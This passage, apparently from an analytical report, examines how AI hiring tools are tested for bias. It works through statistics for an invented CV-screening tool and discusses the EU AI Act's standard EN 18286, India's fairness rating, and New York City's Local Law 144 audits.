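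√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.069

and multiplying by 1.645 gives an interval of about ±11 points. The measured gap is zero, but the real gap could plausibly be larger than ten points, so Alder hasn't shown that the tool meets its tolerance. Twice as many people reduce the interval to about ±8 points, and the same tool passes:

| Qualified people tested, A and B | Measured true positive rates, A and B | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Ordinary test at the 5% level | Equivalence test |
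|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 80% and 80% | −11 to 11 | Pass | Fail |
| 200 and 100 | 80% and 80% | −8 to 8 | Pass | Pass |
| 100 and 50 | 80% and 68% | −1 to 25 | Pass | Fail |

The bottom row best supports the draft's approach. The tool misses nearly a third of Group B's qualified applicants and a fifth of Group A's, but an ordinary test would find no significant difference.

One drawback of this approach is that it fails many tools that treat the groups equally. Suppose the real rates are both 80%. With samples of 200 and 100 qualified people, the measured gap has to be under two points, so Alder has only about a 31% chance of passing. With 400 and 200 people, the chance rises to about 79%.

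Alder's usual tolerance of five points requires a far larger sample. Even if the measured gap were zero, Alder would need about 520 qualified people from Group A and 260 from Group B. At the example's proportions, recruiters would have to judge about 2,080 applications by hand instead of 400.

A large software company could afford this, but a small one might not be able to. Some groups are also too small for anyone to test properly. An employer might receive only a dozen applications a year from blind people. Providers under pressure will be tempted to leave such groups out of the profile or to widen the tolerance. With a limit of 20 points, the tool in the top row would pass without any extra data. An auditor would then have to judge whether the provider had adequately justified that limit, which is much harder than checking the arithmetic.

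### Outputs and real-world outcomes

The draft makes testing mandatory for a system's data and output but only recommends it for real-world outcomes. Outcomes can be much less equal than output. The CV-screening tool selects 80% of qualified applicants from each group, so its output is equal on that measure. Suppose recruiters then interview 72 of the 80 it selected from Group A but only 24 of the 40 from Group B. That means 72% of Group A's qualified applicants get an interview, compared with 48% of Group B's. Alder could pass the mandatory tests without anyone noticing this gap.

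Napolitano describes a case in which outcomes were what mattered. The campaign group Global Witness studied who saw job advertisements on Facebook. In France, women were 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisements didn't target either sex. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator both found discrimination in 2025, but they could act only after an outside group had measured the audiences. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision and argued that its system looks for the people most likely to be interested.

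A practical reason for making outcome testing optional is that a company that sells a hiring tool to 500 employers may never learn whom they interviewed. But the employers know, and the provider could require them by contract to share the figures. Alder doesn't have this problem because it both built its tool and uses it.

### India's fairness rating and the software industry

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of the government's telecoms department, has gone further towards judging the system itself. Its 2023 standard, TEC 57050, sets out how to assess and rate an AI system's fairness. Agarwal, who works in the same department, and Nene note that the standard includes certification processes.

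BSA (2023), a software trade association, objected to the draft. Its members include Microsoft, IBM and Workday, which sells recruitment software. BSA pointed out that the draft recognised many fairness metrics and accepted that the right one depends on the context, yet prescribed how to score and test for bias. It argued that this would add cost and complexity, and could make it harder to reduce bias. It wanted the standard to list the factors companies should consider when choosing metrics, and to apply only to high-risk systems.

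BSA also opposed audits by outsiders and recommended self-assessment instead. It argued that there were no agreed criteria for auditing AI bias and no professional body to train or govern the auditors, so the quality of audits would probably depend on their price. It also worried about giving auditors sensitive personal data.

The algebra supports BSA on one point, that no single measure is right for every use. A combined score doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a rating averaged the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate, precision and selection rate. The original CV-screening tool would have an average gap of about 8 points, and the version that satisfied Birch, which selects 70 people from Group B, about 13. Alder's version would rate better, but only because somebody chose those four measures and weighted them equally. Adding a second measure based on selection rates could reduce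 Birch's disadvantage.

BSA's case for self-assessment is weaker. A company that chooses the measure, sets the limit and checks the result has an interest in passing, and BSA's members would be among those companies. The complaint about immature auditing was reasonable in January 2023, but accreditation for AI auditors and testers has begun since then. The complaint also applies to self-assessment, because a company's own staff would have no criteria to rely on either.

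### Who should choose the measure

Because the provider knows the most about its system and can account for differences between settings such as a hospital and a bank, the European draft lets it choose the fairness measure but requires it to justify the choice. The people affected won't normally see that justification. Napolitano points out that only providers and the authorities see the bias profile, and that people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose or what it considers acceptable. A provider that expects only a busy official to read its reasons has little incentive to choose a measure that would cost it money.

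A standards committee could choose instead, which would make results easier to compare. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, doubt that European committees have the legitimacy to do so. Their members are mainly technical experts, and legislators have left them with hard questions about values. The committees lack a mandate to answer these questions on their own authority, and may never reach agreement if they consult all the interested parties. Davis and Schmidt also see a risk that the standards will be either too vague to help or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. The public can't easily follow the debate because, as ETUC notes, standards projects are confidential while they are being developed.

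Elected legislators have a mandate that standards committees lack, but they have mostly avoided deciding what fairness means. Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026) introduces a paper on four EU laws, including the AI Act. The paper's abstract describes the legal meaning of fairness as still unclear. A legislature can choose a measure for one use without defining fairness for every system, as New York City did when it required audits of hiring tools to compare selection rates.

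The people affected have the most at stake, but their interests differ. A qualified applicant from Group B benefits from a high true positive rate. A less qualified one might do better under equal selection rates, and an applicant from Group A could lose her interview to make room. Consultation can bring out these interests, but somebody still has to choose between them. TS 12791 requires the stakeholders who helped set the acceptance criteria to indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates, but it doesn't state what happens if they aren't.

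For a use such as hiring, it is probably best to divide the work. Legislators, after consulting the people affected, should choose at least one measure that every employer has to report, because only legislators can be voted out for choosing badly. Providers could add measures that suit their own systems. Standards committees are well placed to settle the technical questions, such as how many people a test needs and how to calculate the interval, because the answers depend much less on values.

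If employers also had to publish their measures, tolerances and test results, a rejected applicant from Group B could see that Alder's test was too small to show that the tool meets even a ten-point limit.

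## EN 18286 and the EU AI Act

Alder, the invented employer with the CV-screening tool, has so far followed standards by choice. From 2 December 2027 it will also have to follow the high-risk rules of the EU AI Act, which cover software that filters job applications. The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system, and lighter ones on the deployer, which uses it. Alder is both, even though it has never sold the tool, because a company that uses its own system in-house still counts as a provider.

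EN 18286 is the first European standard developed to support the Act. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, so it is a process standard like ISO/IEC 42001, but following it has legal consequences.

### From essential requirements to a presumption

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by setting "essential requirements" in law, which describe in general terms what a product must achieve, and leaving the technical detail to standards. In the AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 contain these requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system.

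The European Commission first asks the standards bodies for a standard, which it did for AI in 2023. It amended that request in 2025, after the Act had become law. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the text. The public can comment on the draft, and the national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission then assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity.

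CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, says the standard was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

Suppose an inspector asks Alder in 2028 to show that its quality management system complies with the Act. Without the standard, Alder would have to explain how its own procedures meet every requirement of Article 17, and the inspector could dispute each step. If Alder can show that it meets the clauses of EN 18286, the inspector has to accept the system unless she can show what is wrong with it. Because evidence can rebut this presumption, the European Commission slightly overstated its effect in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, which described companies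 that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant".

It is also unclear whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, which places a duty on the company. In its 2025 request to the standards bodies, the European Commission described the presumption as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Yet the Commission also asked for a standard on Article 17, and its reply to the Ombudsman discussed whether another standard could give a presumption for that article. An inspector will probably accept EN 18286, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could dispute whether the presumption applies to Article 17.

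The presumption would cover only Alder's quality management. Conformity with EN 18286 is no defence if the inspector finds that the tool itself breaks the Act's rules on data or accuracy.

### Article 17 beside the standard

Article 17 lists thirteen things that a quality management system must include. The table matches some of them with clauses of the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Some clause numbers differ in the published edition. The last column gives BSI's (2026) view of what ISO/IEC 42001 offers for the same duty. BSI has an interest here, since it sells standards and audits.

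| Duty in Article 17 | Draft clause | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | 4.4 | Nothing equivalent |
| Procedures for design, verification and validation | 8.3 and 8.4 | Requirements for the process, with controls that the organisation selects |
| Data management | 8.5 | Controls that the organisation selects |
| Monitoring after release | 9.4 | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
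| Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | Nothing equivalent |
| Communication with authorities | 7.3 | Nothing equivalent |

The gaps in ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concern a company's duties to outside parties. A certified company still has these duties, but it would have to work out for itself how to, for example, report an incident to an authority.

**Data management.** Article 17 requires systems and procedures for handling data, including its collection, labelling, filtering and retention. The draft's clause on the subject takes up less than a page. Alder could write a procedure that sets out who may add past CVs to the training data, how recruiters label them, when staff may remove one and how long Alder keeps them. Each training set would then have a file recording where its CVs came from and every change staff made.

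An auditor could pick the training set behind the current version of the tool and compare it with its file. If the file lists 6,000 CVs and the set contains 5,400, somebody removed 600 without recording it. If most of the missing CVs had career gaps, the tool would have learned mainly from people who never took time out to look after a child. A check on data management should expose the missing record, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining 5,400 CVs fairly represent applicants. Article 10 and the draft standards on data and bias address that question.

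For monitoring after release, Article 17 refers to Article 72, which requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider has to write a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. The draft standard covers monitoring in about two pages.

Alder's plan might require recruiters to reread one in five of the CVs that the tool rejects. Suppose that in one quarter the tool selects 90 people from Group A and 45 from Group B, and interviews suggest that 80 and 30 of them are qualified. The recruiters reread 22 of the 110 rejected CVs from Group A and 31 of the 155 from Group B. They find four qualified people in each sample. Multiplying by five gives about 20 qualified people whom the tool missed in each group, so the estimated true positive rates are

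80 / (80 + 20) = 80% for Group A, and 30 / (30 + 20) = 60% for Group B.

A recruiter who noticed only that both samples contained four mistakes would have missed a gap of 20 percentage points. But four CVs are very little evidence. Group B's real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so Alder should reread more CVs before deciding what has happened. The record would contain the plan, the samples, the calculation and whatever Alder did next.

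If Alder concludes that the tool has unlawfully discriminated, it may also have to report this to the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and a provider generally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Alder dealt with a similar problem through its own corrective action and didn't have to report it to any authority. Article 72 still doesn't specify how many CVs Alder should reread or how large a gap should concern it.

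### Quality as compliance

BSI contrasts EN 18286 with ISO's general vocabulary, which defines quality as how well something's characteristics fulfil requirements, including those of customers. By that definition, Alder's recruiters could call the tool excellent because it saves them time. The draft of EN 18286 instead defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers, and it includes explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

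This closes some of the gaps in ISO/IEC 42001, which ties risks to an organisation's own objectives and lets it choose the scope of its management system. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, Alder could leave out its warehouse software. The Act limits this freedom because it also lists software that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. If Alder built that software itself, it needs a quality management system that covers it.

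If quality means compliance, it is only as demanding as the law. This is a drawback because the Act doesn't specify whether selection rates or true positive rates should be equal. Alder and Birch, the two invented employers with incompatible limits, could both have high-quality tools in this sense, as long as neither breaks discrimination law.

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 instead of commissioning a new standard. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, citing fundamental differences between the two management systems' concepts of risk and purposes.

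ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define risk differently, which affects what a risk analysis covers. In ISO/IEC 42001, a risk can be good or bad and can fall on the organisation itself. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Alder could list a possible lawsuit and a possible saving in recruiters' time in the same risk register. Under the AI Act, the saving isn't a risk, and the analysis has to start with what could happen to the applicant.

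A company that already conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 can expect to reuse its training records and internal audits, and to write new procedures for dealing with the authorities. One annex of the draft EN 18286 matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, and another does the same for ISO 9001. The draft also allows a provider to build the new requirements into an existing system, as a maker of medical devices might do.

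### An annex on consulting affected people

Annex A of the draft describes how a provider can consult interested parties about fundamental rights and estimate the risk and impact for the people a system affects. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026*, the published edition also covers both topics. For Alder, the obvious people to consult are rejected applicants.

But Annex A, which fills two of the draft's roughly 55 pages, is labelled "informative", meaning it contains guidance and no requirements. An auditor who finds that Alder never spoke to an applicant can't report a nonconformity against the annex, or against the advice on engagement in ISO/IEC 42001. This is a weak point in a standard that is supposed to protect fundamental rights, because a company can estimate from its own data how often a tool rejects qualified people, but not what those people lose by being rejected.

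### The standards that are still missing

A harmonised standard ends with an Annex ZA, which matches its clauses with the legal provisions they aim to cover. Providers should read this annex before they rely on the standard, because the presumption of conformity applies only to provisions the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything", but the announcement singles out Article 17 and leaves risk management, cybersecurity and logging to other standards.

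Those standards are less advanced:

| Subject | Document | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Drafts, with the bias draft open for comment from October 2026 |
| Logging and transparency | prEN 18229, in several parts | Under development, with the part on logging out for comment in May 2026 |
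| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, with a Slovenian edition dated July 2026 in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) |

The most important gap is risk management (prEN 18228), because several other duties depend on it. Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures against them. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and update the analysis with what it learns from monitoring. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand.

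In the original example, Alder's tool rejects 30 of 150 qualified applicants, 20 from Group A and ten from Group B. Article 9 requires Alder to judge whether that is acceptable but sets no numerical limit. The draft of EN 18286 has only about a page on actions to address risks, so it can hardly settle the question. A standard on risk management could set a limit, prescribe a method for choosing one, or leave the choice to Alder. If it leaves the choice to Alder, two employers could follow a complete set of European standards and still reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

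The Commission's checklist for assessing standards suggests that it wants something firmer. Under the checklist, a harmonised standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should also deal with the design and properties of the product, not with a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this last requirement badly because it has one clause on competence and another on resources. The law is more at fault than the standard, because Article 17 itself requires the provider to manage its resources. The AI Act is a product law that also regulates how a company runs itself, while the usual checklist was written for products like machines and toys.

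In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against this checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the standards bodies responded to the delays that followed by adopting an "exceptional package of measures" in October 2025. The measures included having a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the aim was to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The bias draft opened for public comment only in October of that year, so it has almost no chance of meeting that date.

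### Why the high-risk duties start later

The duties for systems on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring tools, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, were due to start a year later. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first duties would have begun.

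The main reason was the missing standards. A recital in the Council of the EU's (2026) pre-adoption text refers to their "delayed preparation" and describes standards as the source of technical solutions for providers. The Act never made standards compulsory, so Alder could in theory have complied without them, but it would have had to guess how much testing an inspector would expect and perhaps rebuild its procedures when the standards arrived. Making that guess would be much harder for a small software company than for a large one that can pay lawyers to do it.

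The delay also makes applicants wait another sixteen months for the Act's protection. A later start date lets more tools escape the high-risk duties, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If Alder stopped developing its CV-screening tool before December 2027, it could keep using the tool for years without meeting the provider's high-risk duties, though discrimination law would still apply.

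If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as a cited standard. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

### Providers who assess themselves

A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment before it goes into service. For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring, credit scoring and education, the provider carries out this assessment itself, with no outside review required. Alder would check that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examine the tool's technical documentation against the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and check that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity,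 add the CE mark, and register the tool in an EU database.

The provider also decides beforehand whether its system is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as one that performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a standard layout could be exempt. Alder's tool can't be, because it evaluates applicants from their personal data, which is profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

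Biometric systems have stricter rules. The Act bans facial emotion recognition, which estimates people's feelings from their faces, for most uses at work and in schools, and lists it as high-risk elsewhere. A company that sells such software to shops can choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. If the standards don't exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it needs a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the restricted part also needs an outside assessment. By October 2026 the Commission had cited only EN 18286 among these standards, so the company can't yet assess itself.

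Because the standards are missing, a company whose AI reads shoppers' faces needs an outside assessor. Oddly, a company whose AI decides who gets a job interview may assess itself even if it follows no standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device is subject to that product's rules, which often require assessment by a notified body.

Self-assessment has advantages. It costs less than outside certification, doesn't depend on a supply of trained assessors, and is done by the people who know the tool best. A false declaration is also risky, because authorities can demand the documents for ten years and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Outside certification can also fail, since the PIP breast implant scandal showed that a dishonest company can deceive a certifier.

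But an inspector needs a reason to open a file, and wrongly rejected applicants rarely know enough to provide one. Self-assessment therefore seems best suited to systems whose failures are easy to notice, and failures in hiring are hard to notice. As a reasonable compromise, authorities could inspect a random sample of hiring tools from the EU database every year and repeat the providers' own tests.

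### Who writes the standards

Because EN 18286 has legal effect, it matters who wrote it. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and the Act gives their standards a part in protecting fundamental rights, which EU product standards had rarely covered. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24) (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each, while 9% of all members represented civil society.

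The Commission, by contrast, told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. The two counts are fairly close. If 78 of the 143 members came from companies and consultancies, the other 65 made up 45%, and counting seven of the consultants as "independents" would turn that into a majority. Outsiders can't check how members were classified, because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login and the platform's member list doesn't give employers. Participants also agree to a code of conduct that restricts what they may reveal about one another's identity and affiliation.

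The campaigners sent the Commission questions in December 2024. Three weeks later, the European Commission (2025) answered that it was "not responsible for the content" of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them, and that it could only review the results and decide whether to endorse them. It accepted that including fundamental rights in a product safety law might look like a new challenge.

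In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It relied on two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The campaigners argued that if standards are law, the people who write them should follow the principles that govern lawmaking.

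The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. Anjinho (2025) asked the Commission detailed questions about its role in monitoring the standards and requested to inspect documents. One question was how the Commission could disclaim responsibility when the court had required it to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

The Commission was less dismissive in its reply than in its first answer, and accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and for assessing the final drafts. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and explain the law to the experts, but they have no vote and don't draft anything. The European Parliament and member states can also object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

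The Commission conceded little on secrecy. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, so the court's ruling on public access doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It said releasing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. It rejected applying its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, because they would exclude AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs.

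The last point is sound, because a committee without anyone who has built a high-risk system would probably write requirements that nobody could follow. But it doesn't answer the campaigners' other, milder request to publish who employs each expert. An engineer from Microsoft can contribute just as much when her employer is named. The argument about drafts is even weaker, because the public most needs the minutes while a text can still change.

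The Commission attached an answer from CEN and CENELEC, whose rules keep working documents within the bodies taking part in the work. They pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, through the national standards bodies. They also argued that they had informed the public about AI standards more than usual, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

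The newsletter comes from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which has tried to change the process from inside. Together with Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, it persuaded JTC 21 to set up a task group on inclusiveness in January 2023, and an ETUC representative has chaired it since. ETUC also takes part in technical discussions. Its EU operating grants for all standards work average €366,000 a year, compared with €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC. The Commission acknowledges that groups like these still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a lack of specialist skills.

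Civil society still had some influence on EN 18286. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for it, and ANEC's experts contributed from the beginning. The standard was therefore not written by a few technology companies alone, though nobody outside the committee can tell whose proposals succeeded.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission again. In the letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness, but said important issues remained unresolved, above all public access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants. Anjinho also noted that the court had never decided whether the public interest extends to documents about the drafting.

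The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the outcome under a headline that accurately reported the request for more transparency but omitted the finding in the Commission's favour.

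The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to follow her suggestions. But by the Commission's own reasoning, people have had a right to see EN 18286 since it was cited in October, because a cited standard is part of EU law. They still have no right to see the committee's minutes, which might show why the advice on consulting affected people ended up in an annex without requirements.

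## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

The EU's high-risk rules won't apply to hiring tools until December 2027, but New York City has enforced a much narrower law since July 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers to have an auditor compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law prescribes a single fairness measure, a choice the European drafts leave to each provider.

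### Audits, publication and notice

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, for screening job applicants or candidates for promotion. It doesn't cover ordinary spreadsheets or calculators. Employers and employment agencies must comply with the law even if another company built the tool.

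Suppose Alder, the invented employer with the CV-screening tool, opens an office in New York. Before using the tool there, it needs a bias audit less than a year old from an independent auditor. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for Alder or the tool's vendor or have a financial interest in either. But Alder chooses and pays the auditor, and the rule's definition of an independent auditor doesn't include any training or accreditation requirement.

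Alder must then post a summary on its careers page. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's selection rate, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require Alder to publish any of this.

At least ten business days before using the tool, Alder must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use it and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. A notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but Local Law 144 doesn't require Alder to provide one.

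The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

### How an employer can fall outside the law

The law applies only if an employer uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In practice, employers decide whether they meet this condition, although the law doesn't explicitly give them this role, because the condition depends on how their own staff use the tool.

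The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, wrote a rule that narrows the phrase to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, lets it overrule other conclusions, or gives it more weight "than any other criterion in the set". According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal was meant to cover most such tools.

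Alder's tool rejects 255 of 400 applicants before anybody reads their CVs, so the law clearly applies. Suppose Alder then asks a recruiter to score every CV too, and ranks applicants by an average that weights the two scores equally. The tool would need an audit if its score counted for 51%, but at 50% it no longer outweighs every other criterion, so Alder can argue that it doesn't need one.

An applicant can't see how much weight an employer gives a hiring tool's score, and the stated weights may mean little if the recruiter sees that score before choosing her own. Wright and colleagues note that two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 paper, calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered".

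### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The published comparison is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. The most selected group always has a ratio of 1. Alder's tool selects 45% of men and 27.5% of women, so the women's ratio is

27.5 / 45 = 0.61

American employers have long compared this figure with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests that a practice may have a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it to. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) might then investigate. Four-fifths of 45% is 36%, so Alder would need to select 72 women instead of 55 to reach the threshold.

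The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't require tools to meet it or any other passing score. Alder can publish its ratio of 0.61 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. One of the City of New York's own example audits contains a ratio of 0.33.

There is a case for leaving out a passing score, as other versions of the CV-screening tool show:

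| Version | Selection rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% and 27.5% | 80% and 80% | 0.61 |
| The version that satisfied Birch | 45% and 35% | 80% and 100% | 0.78 |
| A perfect tool | 50% and 25% | 100% and 100% | 0.50 |

All three ratios fall below 0.8, and the tool that makes no mistakes has the lowest. A strict limit of 0.8 would block it. A low ratio is better treated as a reason to investigate, since it can't show whether the groups' qualifications differ or recruiters have misjudged them.

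For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss disparities in who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and four women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

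Auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, which can reveal differences that separate figures for sex and race miss. In the city's example of a CV-screening audit, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.79. The tool selected seven of the 17 who applied, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because such small groups give unstable results, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must explain the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate. These 17 women are 0.7% of the sample, so an auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8.

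### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether applicants could find the audits and notices. They randomly selected 391 employers from a list made up mainly of those that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. The list also included leading internship providers and companies already found in a pilot study. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

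| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York jobs listed | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without New York jobs listed | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. Including companies from the pilot study probably raised the number of audits found, since the pilot had looked for employers that had published one. But the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email.

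The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have given it too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have been unaware of the law, been waiting for an auditor, or decided to keep a bad result private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. One company published an audit with a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

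Publication remained rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

### Missing results

In the audits in the Cornell study, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, which Wright and colleagues summarise, said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

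Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but the law gives employers a reason to hide them. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.61 gives evidence to the EEOC and to applicants' lawyers, while one that publishes nothing risks a modest fine if caught. One employer had removed its audit from its website before the study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, but the employer may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

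In New York, the public can get a misleading picture even if an auditor reports every figure honestly, because the client decides whether to publish the report. The incentive was different in the Gujarat pollution trial, where auditors falsely reported that plants complied.

### What auditors have to work with

Auditors need to know each applicant's sex and race, and PYMNTS reports that many employers don't record them. The rule leaves people in unknown categories out of the ratios. Suppose half of Alder's applicants don't state their sex:

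| | Men | Women | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Selected | 45 | 40 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 40% | 30% |

The published ratio would be a reassuring 40 / 45 = 0.89, but the true ratio is still 0.61 if the unknown column consists of 100 men, of whom the tool selected 45, and 100 women, of whom it selected 15. Alder has to publish the number of people in the unknown column but not how many of them the tool selected. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes similar cases, in which an audit's published rate and a figure the auditor had already calculated support opposite conclusions.

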